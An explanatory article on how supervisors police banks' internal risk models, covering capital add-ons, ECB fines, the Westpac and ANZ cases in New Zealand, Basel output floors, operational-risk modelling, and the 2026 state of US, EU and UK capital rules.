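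Prescott (2004), in *Auditing and Bank Capital Regulation*, argued for another remedy: supervisors should audit banks most often when they claim to need the least capital, since a bank has no reason to exaggerate its risk. This makes understated risk more likely to be discovered without increasing the total number of audits.

Heavy penalties also have a drawback, because supervisors often cannot tell a biased estimate from an unlucky one. An honest analyst could easily arrive at the low figure after a run of good years. A fine large enough to deter dishonest banks would also fall on honest ones, which might respond by overestimating risk or giving up their models.

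The condition is easier to meet in trading, where a supervisor sees about 250 results a year. Cuoco and Liu (2006), in *An analysis of VaR-based capital requirements*, modelled a bank that reports its own value-at-risk and is penalised for exceptions. They found that such rules can be very effective at limiting risk and getting the bank to reveal it. The traffic-light multipliers come close to this but still leave a small incentive to understate risk. Lending produces far less evidence each year, so the chance of detecting understated risk depends mainly on how well the supervisor understands the model.

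The calculation treats a bank as a single person who knows the true figure. In practice, analysts choose among many plausible methods, and managers may question a high result more closely than a low one. A bank can therefore end up with a biased model without anyone lying, in which case a fine for deliberate misreporting would have little effect.

### Does it matter who the supervisor is?

If a bank's honesty depends on its chance of being caught, it should report differently to a strict supervisor than to a lenient one. The United States offers an unusually clean test because federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a schedule fixed in advance, so banks cannot choose the more lenient examiner. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did.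 The same banks also reported worse loans and higher capital ratios under federal examiners.

Most of these were ordinary banks without internal models, and the examiners graded each bank as a whole. But the study shows that the same rules can give different results at the same bank within a few years, depending on who applies them.

In November 2014 the ECB took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks, while smaller banks stayed under their national supervisors. This allowed a comparison that bears more closely on banks' models. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) compared the capital that banks in the two groups had to hold for loans to the same company. The requirement rose at banks that moved to the ECB relative to those that did not. The paper also found that national supervisors had treated larger banks more leniently, and that the ECB removed this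 advantage.

The finding fits the results of the ECB's Targeted Review, which also raised banks' requirements, and Mariathasan and Merrouche's finding about weak legal powers and stretched supervisors. However, higher requirements are not necessarily more accurate. Haselmann and colleagues found that banks' risk estimates became less informative under the ECB, and that particularly risky lending shifted towards the smaller banks that it did not supervise directly. They concluded that the ECB treated banks more equally than national supervisors had, but knew less about them.

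## Capital add-ons and the withdrawal of permission

A bank ordered to correct an underestimate of risk keeps what it has already saved, so supervisors also have stronger measures, ranging from a deadline for repairs to withdrawing permission to use the model. They can also choose between covering the risk left out of a model's estimate and punishing the bank for the omission.

| Measure | Effect on the bank | Basis in EU law | Who must prove what |
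|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on approval | Keeps the model but must correct a fault by a deadline | The permission decision, under Article 143 of the Capital Requirements Regulation for credit models | The bank must show that it has corrected the fault |
| Limitation | Must raise an estimate, or leave some loans out of the model, until it corrects the fault | The permission decision, or Article 101 of the Capital Requirements Directive | The supervisor must identify the fault, and the bank must show that it has gone |
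| Higher multiplier | Must multiply its trading-risk figure by a larger number | The Regulation's backtesting rules, or Article 101 for other faults | The exception count is usually enough, unless the bank can explain the exceptions |
| Capital add-on | Must hold extra capital because of a particular weakness | Article 101 | The supervisor must identify a material weakness |
| Fine | Loses money but may keep the model | Article 18 of Regulation 1024/2013, for banks the ECB supervises | The ECB must establish a breach and the bank's degree of fault |
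| Withdrawal of permission | Must use the standardised approach for some or all of its assets | Article 101 | The supervisor must establish that the bank no longer meets the conditions, and the bank must then show that this hardly matters or that it can recover in time |

A capital add-on of 100 million makes a bank safer because shareholders must fund 100 million more of it, and that money stays in the bank to absorb losses. A fine of the same size reduces the bank's capital by 100 million, leaving it less able to absorb losses.

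Article 101 requires supervisors to review every approved model at least once every three years. If a bank stops meeting the conditions for approval, it must either satisfy the supervisor that the effect is immaterial or present a plan to comply again by a deadline. The supervisor must reject a plan that is unlikely to work. If the bank is unlikely to comply by the deadline, the supervisor must revoke its permission to use the model or restrict it to the parts of the business that comply.

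The law used to require supervisors to revoke permission for a trading model with numerous exceptions, or to make the bank improve it promptly. Since July 2024, according to the text in Better Regulation's *Ongoing review of the permission to use internal approaches*, they must "review the conditions" for a failing desk's permission or require improvements. The wording is weaker, but the practice has changed less, because under the new market-risk rules a desk that fails its tests moves to the standardised approach anyway.

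Under *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (2024), national authorities in the EU can also fine banks for breaches such as acting without a required permission or ignoring the conditions attached to one. They must be able to fine a bank up to 10% of its annual net turnover, or up to twice the profit it made from the breach if they can calculate it. While a breach continues, they can also charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day, for up to six months.

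The Reserve Bank of New Zealand, which is both the central bank and the bank supervisor, puts many of these measures into a bank's conditions of registration, the terms on which the bank may operate. It can raise one bank's minimum capital ratio or withdraw its accreditation, New Zealand's term for permission to use internal models. Accredited banks must tell the Reserve Bank about significant changes to their models, and since 2022 their risk-weighted assets have had to be at least 85% of the standardised figure. Much of the burden of proof is on the bank, whose directors must regularly sign statements that it has complied with its conditions.

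A euro-area bank can ask the ECB's Administrative Board of Review to re-examine a supervisory decision, or go to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Winning in court may not save the bank much money. In 2018 the ECB fined the French bank Crédit Agricole and two of its subsidiaries €4.8 million in total for breaking the rules on capital. The ECB's *Published sanctions and statistics* lists those penalties as annulled, but the rest of the decisions stood. In 2022 the ECB fined the same three companies €4.77 million. In New Zealand, a bank can seek judicial review, in which a judge decides whether the Reserve Bank acted lawfully.

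### A small add-on and a full withdrawal

Two banks each have 40 billion of loans. Their models give the loans an average risk weight of 50%, compared with 65% under the standardised approach. Each bank therefore has risk-weighted assets of 20 billion with its model and 26 billion without it. Each needs capital equal to 10.5% of its risk-weighted assets, which is the 8% minimum plus a 2.5% buffer. The supervisor finds the same fault in both models and considers either an add-on of 0.5% of risk-weighted assets or complete withdrawal of permission to use the model.

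| Millions | Strong bank | Weak bank |
|---|---|---|
| Capital the bank has | 3,000 | 2,200 |
| Capital needed with the model | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Capital to spare | 900 | 100 |
| Capital needed with the add-on | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| Capital to spare | 800 | 0 |
| Capital needed after withdrawal | 2,730 | 2,730 |
| Capital to spare | 270 | −530 |

Withdrawal raises each bank's requirement by 630 million, or 30%. The strong bank can absorb that. The weak bank would fall 530 million short, although its loans and capital have not changed. It could sell new shares, but investors would know why it needed the money. To shrink instead, it would have to shed about 7.8 billion of loans, nearly a fifth of its lending. A supervisor might well worry that the announcement would frighten depositors and cause the failure that capital rules are meant to prevent.

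If withdrawal is the supervisor's only power, the bank can count on this reluctance. Suppose again that shareholders' money costs 10 percentage points a year more than borrowing. Withdrawal would cost either bank 63 million a year, but if the bank thinks there is only a one in ten chance of it, the expected cost is 6.3 million. The add-on costs 10 million a year, and it is the stronger deterrent because the supervisor can impose it without endangering either bank.

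An add-on can also be too small. In the earlier example, a bank saved 182 million of capital by understating the default probability on 10 billion of loans. An add-on of 100 million would leave it 82 million better off than if it repaired the model, giving it a reason to delay. A deadline, with a larger add-on for missing it, would remove that reason. The supervisor can also withdraw permission for one type of loan or risk at a time, so that the bank faces several modest increases in required capital instead of one large one.

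The output floor should make full withdrawal less drastic. Once the floor applies in full, a bank's model-based risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the standardised figure, so losing every model could raise them by at most 38% (1 ÷ 0.725 = 1.38).

### Westpac and ANZ in New Zealand

Only four banks in New Zealand are accredited to use internal models, and the Reserve Bank sanctioned two of them within two years. In 2017 it required Westpac New Zealand to commission an independent review of whether it was following the rules for these models. The reviewers found that 17 of the bank's 35 capital models had no approval. Since gaining accreditation in 2008, the bank had also used 32 other models, 21 of them unapproved.

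The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Westpac capital requirements increased after breaching regulatory obligations* (2017) describes a penalty that raised Westpac's minimum total capital ratio by two percentage points, from 8% to 10%, or from 10.5% to 12.5% with the buffer. The Reserve Bank gave the bank 18 months to correct the faults or risk losing its accreditation, and Westpac promised to keep its total capital above 15.1% until it had corrected them.

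Westpac could meet these terms without raising any money. It reported a total capital ratio of 16.1% at the end of September 2017, in a statement published on the news site Scoop. The promise left it only one percentage point to spare, so it restricted the bank more than the add-on did. The Reserve Bank accepted that Westpac had not tried to reduce its requirement, which may explain the mild treatment.

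The threat seems to have worked. In November 2019 the Reserve Bank of New Zealand let Westpac keep its accreditation and announced that it would remove the add-on from 31 December. The Reserve Bank's *Westpac successfully completes remediation process* (2019) describes some of Westpac's processes and models as "peer-leading", though Westpac still had to meet several continuing requirements. This praise is weaker evidence than a comparison of the new models' predictions with later losses would be, because the supervisor was judging a repair it had ordered itself.

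ANZ New Zealand lost its permission to model its own operational risk after it stopped using its approved model in December 2014. According to ANZ's *Operational Risk Capital non-compliance* (2019), the bank had taken the final result of an older model, which it had retired without the Reserve Bank's approval, and increased it each year as the business grew. In effect, it was no longer modelling the risk. The bank discovered this in April 2019.

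During that time, ANZ's directors had signed statements that the bank was complying. The fault was discovered only because the Reserve Bank had encouraged ANZ to review how it prepared those statements. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Reserve Bank censures ANZ* (2019) attributes the fault to a persistent weakness in ANZ's internal checks. The Reserve Bank had not noticed the missing model either, which is the drawback of relying so heavily on directors' signatures.

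The Reserve Bank revoked ANZ's accreditation for operational risk and moved the bank to the standardised approach. This raised its capital requirement for that risk by NZ$277 million, or about 60%, to NZ$760 million. ANZ's total capital ratio fell by 0.6 percentage points and its common equity ratio by 0.4. The increase equalled only about 2% of the bank's total capital of NZ$12.46 billion, and the decision did not affect its credit models. Shares in its Australian parent fell by as much as 3% after the announcement, according to SBS's *RBNZ censures ANZ on capital requirements*.

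The case shows that a supervisor will withdraw permission when the effect is small enough for the bank to bear. It is weaker evidence of how a supervisor would treat a fault in a large bank's main credit model. ANZ may also have lost little in the long run, since the Reserve Bank was already proposing to move every bank to a new standardised approach for operational risk, partly because of "proven weaknesses" in internal models.

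### ECB fines for misused models

The ECB has fined several banks for ignoring the limits of their permission or the conditions attached to it.

| Bank | Date of decision | Breach | Duration | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helaba, Germany | January 2023 | Changed its market-risk model without the ECB's consent | | €6.8 million |
| BNP Paribas Fortis, Belgium | November 2024 | Used credit models that it knew had severe faults | 31 quarters | €10.4 million |
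| SEB's three Baltic banks | March 2025 | Left out a safety margin that the ECB had required | 26 months | €1.2 million |
| Belfius, Belgium | June 2025 | Missed the deadline for installing approved new models | Nearly 14 months | €6.9 million |
| BofA Securities Europe, France | February 2026 | Used its model for positions that its permission did not cover | Six reporting periods | €6.2 million |

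To set a penalty, the ECB rates the bank's misconduct and the effect of the breach, then combines the two on a five-step scale from "minor" to "extremely severe". It fined Belfius, which had until 26 January 2024 to start using its new credit models and submit an audit report on them, but kept using the old ones although the ECB had reminded it of the deadline. *Imposition of an administrative penalty on Belfius Banque SA* (2025) rates the misconduct as high and the effect as medium, which together made the breach "severe". The ECB then took account of the bank's size and of a measure Belfius had taken to offset part of the understatement.

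The ECB (2026) found that BofA Securities Europe, part of Bank of America, had included options on government bonds in its market-risk model while knowing that its permission did not cover them. The bank never asked the ECB to extend the permission, and it reported risk-weighted assets that were too low between 2022 and 2024. Helaba's unapproved change also lowered its reported requirement and went further than the relief the ECB had offered during the pandemic, as A&O Shearman's *ECB imposes one of its biggest fine to date* explains. In the SEB case, the ECB first ordered the three banks to make their estimates more cautious and then fined them when they did not, according to Finadium's *ECB fines SEB Baltics €1.2mn for internal models breach*.

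The BNP Paribas Fortis case lasted longest. Finadium's *ECB fines BNPP Fortis €10.4mn for reporting miscalculated RWA* dates it from 2014 to 2021 and traces it to factoring, in which a bank buys a company's unpaid invoices. The Brussels Times' *European Central Bank imposes €10.4-million fine on BNP Paribas Fortis* reports that the bank identified the faults seven years before telling the ECB, which it did only after developing new models.

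Spread over 31 quarters, the fine comes to about €1.3 million a year. At the same extra cost of shareholders' money as before, a bank would save that much each year by holding €13 million less capital, which is the 8% minimum for about €170 million of risk-weighted assets. A bank short of capital that understated its risk-weighted assets by more than this would have saved more than the fine. BNP Paribas Fortis said that it had been well above its minimum ratios throughout, so it may have gained little.

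Even the largest ECB fines are small for an international bank. In February 2026 the ECB fined J.P. Morgan SE, the American bank's European arm, €12.18 million, a record according to Agence Europe's *Frankfurt institution imposes record €12.2 million fine on JP Morgan* (2026). The directive's limit of 10% of turnover would allow a €100 million fine on a bank with only €1 billion of turnover. The ECB (2026) found that J.P. Morgan SE had misclassified loans to companies for 15 quarters. For 21 quarters, the bank had also left certain transactions out of its calculation of the risk that the other party to a derivative fails to pay, according to Xinhua's *ECB fines JPMorgan 12.2 mln euros over capital reporting error* (2026). These mistakes in reporting risk-weighted assets do not necessarily mean that a model was wrong.

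The directive's other limit on fines is twice the profit from the breach. A fine of that size would not deter a bank interested only in money if the bank expected to be caught less than half the time. Banks also commit breaches without planning to gain from them. The ECB (2025) fined LHV, an Estonian banking group, €405,000 for miscalculating its exposure to the British pound, and attributed the error to serious negligence. Because such a bank did not decide to cheat, a larger fine could not have changed that decision, but it might lead the bank to spend more on its controls.

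Supervisors still impose fines. PwC's *ECB sanctions BIL for breaching ECB decision on internal models* reports a fine of €3.255 million on Banque Internationale à Luxembourg, which had intentionally not applied its approved models to loans already in default.

### How often banks lose or give up their models

The ECB's public list covers fines but not decisions to withdraw a model's permission, so outsiders cannot calculate how often withdrawal happens. The available evidence suggests full withdrawal is rare. Even after its Targeted Review found many faults, the ECB let banks go on using their models, though most of its decisions imposed limitations. In New Zealand, none of the four accredited banks lost all its permissions in the two cases above. The ECB fined Belfius and BofA for their deliberate breaches.

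A low rate of withdrawal could mean that limitations and add-ons usually get models repaired, as at Westpac. It could also mean that supervisors avoid a step they find too drastic. The number of withdrawals does not show which explanation is right, but the length of the breaches can help. Faults that last four, seven or nine years suggest that supervisors often discover them late, and supervisors cannot impose any measure for a fault they have not found.

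Some banks give up models by choice, most clearly in trading, where the EBA expects most EU banks with approved models to return to the standardised approach. The reasons are partly financial. In the example above, a bank with 40 billion of loans needs 630 million less capital if it uses the model, which saves it 63 million a year. A bank with 1 billion of similar loans would save only about 1.6 million a year, and that would have to pay for the data, builders, validators and auditors. A higher standard for models, or a floor that reduces the saving, gives banks more reason to stop using them.

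If banks could stop using their models freely, a bank could drop its model for the loans to which the model gives a high risk weight and keep it for the rest, which would lower its capital requirement without making it safer. Article 149 of the Capital Requirements Regulation therefore normally requires a bank to get permission before it returns to the standardised approach for credit risk, and to show that it is not doing so to reduce its capital requirement. The EU temporarily relaxed these conditions in its 2024 overhaul of the law. It is also hard to know how voluntary some decisions to give up a model are, because a bank that expects a limitation or an expensive repair may prefer to hand back its permission first.

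## Floors and standard rules that limit models

Supervisors have to find understated risk estimates one model at a time before they can correct them. In December 2017 the Basel Committee completed a set of limits that apply to every bank's models, whether or not anyone has found a fault in them. The broadest, the output floor, requires a bank with approved models to calculate its total risk-weighted assets twice, once using its models and once using only the standardised approach. The bank must then use the higher of the modelled total and 72.5% of the standardised total.

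Suppose a bank has 1,000 million of risk-weighted assets under the standardised approach and 600 million under its models. The floor is 725 million, so the bank must use 725 million instead of 600 million. At the 8% minimum, its capital requirement rises from 48 million to 58 million.

An input floor sets a minimum for a single estimate, such as 0.05% for a company's default probability. It prevents a bank from using an extremely low figure for one borrower, but not slightly low figures for thousands of borrowers. The leverage ratio requires capital of at least 3% of total assets, regardless of risk weights. Regulators can also abolish a type of model, so that every bank must use the standardised approach for that risk. The table applies these rules to the same bank, assuming it has total assets of 2,000 million.

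| Rule | Calculation (millions) | Capital needed (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Models with no limit | 600 × 8% | 48 |
| Models with the output floor | 725 × 8% | 58 |
| Leverage ratio | 2,000 × 3% | 60 |
| Models abolished | 1,000 × 8% | 80 |

A bank must meet every rule that applies to it, so this one would need 60 million while it kept its models. With only 1,500 million of total assets, the leverage ratio would ask for 45 million, and the output floor would decide the requirement. (The leverage ratio counts slightly fewer kinds of capital than the 8% minimum does, which the example ignores.)

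### Why regulators cut models back in 2017

The 2017 limits were a response to the differences between banks' figures that the Basel Committee's exercises had found. Mario Draghi, who chaired the group of central bankers and supervisors that oversees the Committee, said the main aim was "reducing the unwarranted variability in risk weights". Hill (2026), in *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Risk-Based Capital Proposals*, quotes the remark to argue that the 2017 agreement was not supposed to raise capital significantly overall.

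The Committee let banks keep using models where they see many defaults and restricted models where they see few. Banks may still model every input for home loans, credit cards and smaller companies. For other banks and companies with annual sales above €500 million, they may estimate only the probability of default. They may no longer use models for long-term shareholdings or operational risk.

### The operational-risk models

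Operational risk is the risk of loss from bad procedures, staff errors or misconduct, computer failures and outside events such as fraud or fire. These losses include fines and legal settlements. Most are small, but a few are very large. Société Générale, a French bank, lost €4.9 billion in 2008 on one trader's unauthorised positions.

Basel II gave banks three ways to calculate capital for operational risk. The simplest set it at 15% of gross income, and another at 12% to 18% depending on the line of business. Under the third, the Advanced Measurement Approach, a bank used its own model to estimate the annual loss it should exceed in only one year in 1,000. The Basel Committee told these banks to use their own past losses, other banks' losses, scenarios their staff devised, and indicators of how well their controls worked.

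Many banks estimated separately how many losses they would have in a year and how large each would be. They then simulated many years and picked the annual total that only one year in 1,000 exceeded. The number of losses is fairly easy to estimate, but nearly all of the result depends on the size of the rare ones, which is harder to estimate.

Say a bank has, on average, ten losses above 1 million a year. If their sizes follow a Pareto distribution, a common choice for very uneven quantities, the chance that any one of them exceeds x million is x^(−a). A lower value of a makes huge losses more common. The single loss that the bank should exceed once in 1,000 years is then:

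10 × x^(−a) = 0.001, so x = 10,000^(1 ÷ a)

| Value of a | Once-in-1,000-years loss |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 464 million |
| 1.35 | 918 million |
| 1.2 | 2,154 million |

The bank has to estimate a from its loss records. The Committee required at least five years of records, which here means about 50 losses. The standard error of the estimate is roughly a ÷ √50, or 0.19 if the true value is 1.35. The bank therefore has about a one in three chance of arriving at less than 400 million or more than 2,800 million when the right answer is 918 million. Halving the error would take 20 years of records, and over that time the bank would have changed its products, computers and most of its staff.

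Even this overstates how well the models work, because it assumes that the bank knows which distribution to use. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dutta and Perry (2006), two economists at American bank regulators, fitted several common distributions to the same banks' losses and got widely different capital figures, some implausibly large. Several curves can fit fifty moderate losses about equally well and diverge only at loss sizes the bank has never seen.

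Borrowing other banks' losses adds data, but it is unclear whether a huge fraud at a trading bank could happen at a mortgage lender. Scenarios produce estimates for events nobody has experienced, so there is nothing to check the estimates against. A bank's own worst loss could also distort the model's results, since a settlement for mis-selling a product stayed in the records for years after the bank stopped selling it.

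In a survey of losses in 2008, the Basel Committee found that the typical bank using the Advanced Measurement Approach held operational-risk capital of about 11% of gross income, well below the 15% required under the simplest method. Some of those banks may have had better controls. But ANZ New Zealand's requirement rose by about 60% when it had to stop using its model, and no one could have shown from its loss records which requirement better matched its risk. When the Committee proposed abolishing the models in March 2016, it said that their complexity and the wide range of methods banks used made capital ratios hard to compare.

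The replacement starts from a business indicator, which adds up several kinds of income and expense. A bank needs 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. For a bank with an indicator of €5 billion:

12% × €1 billion + 15% × €4 billion = €720 million

A multiplier then adjusts the result for the bank's average yearly losses, L, over the past ten years:

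Multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (15 × L ÷ €720 million)^0.8)

| Average yearly losses | Multiplier | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | €390 million |
| €24 million | 0.83 | €597 million |
| €48 million | 1.00 | €720 million |
| €96 million | 1.24 | €894 million |

National regulators may fix the multiplier at 1, as the EU and the UK have done, so a bank there with a long record of fraud needs no more capital under this formula than a careful bank of the same size and business. The formula is easy to check and hard to manipulate, but there is little reason to think it measures the risk better than the models did. Hill, who chairs the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, doubts that a complex standard formula can measure operational risk accurately and has asked for comments on a simpler one. The models had the same weakness and took far more work to build and examine.

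### The dispute over simple rules

Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's head of financial stability, made the best-known case for simple rules in *The dog and the frisbee*, a 2012 speech written with Vasileios Madouros. A dog can catch a frisbee without solving the equations of its flight. Haldane argued that simple rules predict better than complicated ones when data are scarce, because complicated rules fit the accidents of the past. He and Madouros found that, among about 100 large banks, the leverage ratio at the end of 2006 distinguished those that later failed or needed rescue from those that survived, but the risk-weighted ratio did not.

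That is good evidence that the risk weights of 2006 were poor, but weaker evidence for relying on the leverage ratio, because most countries did not yet enforce one and few banks had a reason to arrange their business around it. The argument from scarce data is very strong for operational risk but much weaker for credit cards, where a large bank sees thousands of defaults a year.

Haldane's side also argues that banks will use any freedom in their own favour, and the loan studies by Behn and colleagues and by Plosser and Santos support this. But banks exploit crude rules too. The next table shows the extra capital a bank needs to lend another 100 million to a very safe company or to a risky one. Neither company has a credit rating, so both carry a standardised risk weight of 100%. The bank's model gives the safe company a weight of 20% and the risky one 90%.

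| Rule that decides the bank's requirement | Safe company | Risky company |
|---|---|---|
| Models with no limit | 1.6 million | 7.2 million |
| Output floor | 5.8 million | 5.8 million |
| Leverage ratio | 3.0 million | 3.0 million |

A bank held at the output floor or the leverage ratio needs the same capital for both loans, so it has the same reason to favour the risky one as it had under Basel I. It also has no capital incentive to improve its model, since its requirement is the same whether the model's total is 500 million or 700 million. This is the most serious objection to a floor. The reply is that the objection applies only while the floor binds, and that a bank needs good estimates anyway to price its loans. If a bank would stop measuring risk once its capital requirement no longer depended on it, it was probably making little other use of the measurements.

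In *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013), the economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig proposed a simple and far higher requirement, with shareholders funding 20% to 30% of a bank's total assets. The bank with 2,000 million of assets would need 400 million to 600 million of capital instead of 60 million. Errors in risk weights would then matter much less, because the bank could lose a tenth of its assets and still repay its depositors. It could not do so with 3% capital, so a simple rule at the present level gives up the information in the models without adding much safety.

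Whether to accept such a requirement depends on how much it costs society to fund banks with shareholders' money. Admati and Hellwig argue that shareholders should accept a lower return from a safer bank, and that much of what a bank saves by borrowing comes from tax relief and public guarantees. Regulators who want lower requirements see a real cost. Waller (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Christopher J. Waller*, says that capital requirements "are not free" and weighs them against their costs to customers and the economy. Bowman (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, says that excessive requirements on low-risk lending have pushed business to lenders outside the banking rules.

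American banks won part of this argument in November 2025, when regulators eased the stricter leverage ratio that applies to the largest of them. According to RegReport's *Banking agencies ease leverage capital requirements for largest banks* (2025), the change took effect on 1 April 2026 and was meant to make the ratio a backstop that did not discourage low-risk business. Greg Baer, president of the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, welcomed the end of a "risk-insensitive leverage ratio" as the binding rule, according to FindKnowDo's *Banking Agencies Ease Capital Requirements*.

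American Banker's *Regulators finalize revised leverage rule for big banks* reports that the change reduces required capital by less than 2% for the largest banking groups but by 28% for some of their subsidiaries. An opponent of the change at the Federal Reserve (2025) expected much of the freed capital to go to shareholders, and also warned that banks could move into other business with low risk weights and higher returns than trading government bonds. That risk is greater if the risk weights come from lenient models.

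### Where the final rules stand in December 2026

The Basel Committee's timetable raises the output floor in steps from 50% in 2023 to 72.5% in 2028. The EU started in 2025, and the UK will start on 1 January 2027. The United States has not yet adopted its rules.

| | United States (proposed) | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the main rules | Final vote expected in December 2026 | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
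| Output floor | None | 50% in 2025, 55% in 2026, 72.5% from 2030 | 60% in 2027, 72.5% from 2030 |
| Credit-risk models | Abolished | Kept, with the 2017 limits | Kept, with the 2017 limits |
| New rules for market-risk models | Included, with the standardised figure as a cap | Postponed to 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Operational-risk models | Abolished | Abolished in 2025 | Abolished from 2027 |

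The EU has softened the floor for loans to companies without a credit rating, which are common in Europe. Until the end of 2032, a bank that puts such a company's default probability at 0.5% or less may use a standardised weight of 65% instead of 100% when it calculates the floor. For the safe company in the earlier example, that would cut the capital from 5.8 million to about 3.8 million.

American regulators first proposed their version, with a 72.5% output floor, in July 2023 (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026). It would have raised some requirements by up to 20%, and banks lobbied hard against it (Portfolio, *Lazít a Fed*, 2026, a Hungarian news report). The regulators issued a much milder proposal on 19 March 2026. The Federal Reserve's board voted six to one to release it for comment (ABA Banking Journal, *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements*,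 2026).

The largest American banks now calculate their risk-weighted assets in two ways and must meet the stricter result, as the OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026) explains. For lending, this works like a floor of 100%. The proposal would leave them one calculation, with regulators setting the weights for credit and operational risk. Banks could still use models for trading, and the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would replace value-at-risk with expected shortfall in those models. Hill says a new test of the models would take full effect after three years.

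Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor as the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, cast the dissenting vote. Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, counts more than 20 material points on which the proposal is weaker than the Basel standard. He objects most to the treatment of trading models, where the standardised figure becomes a maximum. If a bank's model gives 600 million of market-risk-weighted assets and the standardised approach gives 1,000 million, the bank uses 600 million. If the model gives 1,100 million, it uses 1,000 million. A bank could therefore gain from a model that underestimates risk, while the maximum would limit the effect of one that overestimates it.

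Losing the floor may matter less in the United States than Barr suggests. The Basel floor applies to a bank's total risk-weighted assets, and under the proposal only trading would still depend on models. If trading made up 10% of a bank's standardised total, the other 90% would keep the bank above the 72.5% floor even if the trading model gave zero. The floor could bind only if trading made up more than 27.5%. *Limited RWA gains support rethink on Fed output floor*, an analysis by Risk.net, found that models were reducing American banks' risk-weighted assets only marginally at the end of 2025. The cap is the more important change, because it applies to trading separately and limits only the figures that are too high.

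Bowman, who led the work on the proposal, says its most significant departure from Basel is the removal of credit models, which raises American banks' requirements compared with those of foreign rivals. Federal Reserve staff still estimate in the *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026) that the largest banks' common equity requirements would fall by 2.4%, or by 4.8% with planned changes to the stress tests.

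Comments closed on 18 June. On 1 December, Bowman told Congress that she expected the Federal Reserve to finalise the rules that month, as Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman*, a Reuters story. According to Portfolio, banks were still asking for changes, including to a proposed capital requirement for unused credit lines that banks can cancel at any time, but their executives and lawyers no longer expected major changes.

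Barr fears that a weak American version will start a "race to the bottom". The law firm Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) also raises the possibility that other countries will relax their rules in response. Bowman replies that countries have always adapted Basel standards to their own laws and markets. She says she would question whether the United States should take part in the Committee if it demanded blind adherence.

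## Home and host supervisors of one bank

A banking group with subsidiaries in several countries usually wants one risk model for all of them. It can then pool its default records, employ one team of builders and validators, and rate borrowers everywhere on the same scale. But a subsidiary is a separate company with its own depositors. *Level of Application of Requirements*, a part of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, generally makes each bank meet the requirements individually, even if the group has plenty of capital. The host supervisor must therefore decide whether to trust a model the group built abroad.

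Suppose a group has 200 billion of company loans, of which 10 billion belong to a foreign subsidiary. Its model puts the average default probability at 0.5% everywhere. That is right at home, but the true figure in the subsidiary's country is 1%. The capital requirements calculated earlier for those two probabilities were 5.57 million and 7.39 million for each 100 million of loans, so the subsidiary's requirement is 182 million too low. For the host supervisor, that is about 25% of the subsidiary's correct requirement, but for the home supervisor it is only about 1.6% of the whole group's.

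| Millions | Subsidiary | Whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Capital needed according to the model | 557 | 11,140 |
| Capital needed with correct estimates | 739 | 11,322 |
| Shortfall | 182 | 182 |
| Shortfall as a share of the correct figure | 25% | 1.6% |

The home supervisor could reasonably treat this as a minor fault. But the host supervisor has a bank with a quarter less capital than it should have, and if that bank fails, the host country's deposit insurance will normally have to pay.

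Supervisors can deal with a shared model in three ways:

| Arrangement | Who examines the model | Who decides for the subsidiary | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The home supervisor | The host, by accepting the home supervisor's approval | The host relies on work it did not do |
| Joint decision | Both, dividing the work | Both together, with a rule for disagreements | Agreement takes time, and one side may lose |
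| Independent approval | Each supervisor separately | The host | The bank goes through the process twice and may need two versions of the model |

New Zealand uses independent approval. Westpac New Zealand and ANZ New Zealand belong to Australian groups, but each needed the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's own permission for its models. The UK changed from joint decisions to independent approval when it left the EU. The UK version of the EU article on *Joint decisions on prudential requirements* no longer contains the paragraphs that set out the joint procedure.

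### How the Basel agreements divide the work

The Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983) replaced the first Concordat, the committee's *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1975). Its two basic principles are that every foreign office of a bank should have a supervisor and that the supervision should be adequate. It divides the work of supervision according to the office's legal form.

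| | Branch | Subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Part of the parent bank | Separate company |
| Solvency (whether it owns more than it owes) | Mainly the home supervisor | Both supervisors |
| Liquidity (whether it can pay what is due today) | Normally the host, in consultation with the home supervisor | Mainly the host |

A branch has no capital of its own to protect its depositors, since it is solvent only if the whole bank is. Some countries nevertheless made foreign branches keep a minimum amount of capital locally. The Basel Committee accepted this requirement as a way to secure a lasting investment and put foreign and domestic banks on a more equal footing.

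The Committee also recommended what each supervisor should do if it found the other's supervision inadequate. A home supervisor should extend its own oversight to the foreign office or discourage the bank from keeping it open. A host should discourage the bank from operating there, forbid it if the law allowed, or attach conditions. But members had not necessarily put these recommendations into law, and bank secrecy could still prevent a home supervisor from seeing a foreign subsidiary's records.

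In 1991 regulators in several countries closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, a fraudulent bank whose main companies were registered in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands and whose managers worked largely in London. No single supervisor had overseen the whole group. The Basel Committee's *Minimum standards for the supervision of international banking groups* (1992) then turned some of the earlier principles into standards that the Group of Ten's supervisors expected one another to observe. The Committee still thought the principles sound and blamed a lack of effort in applying them.

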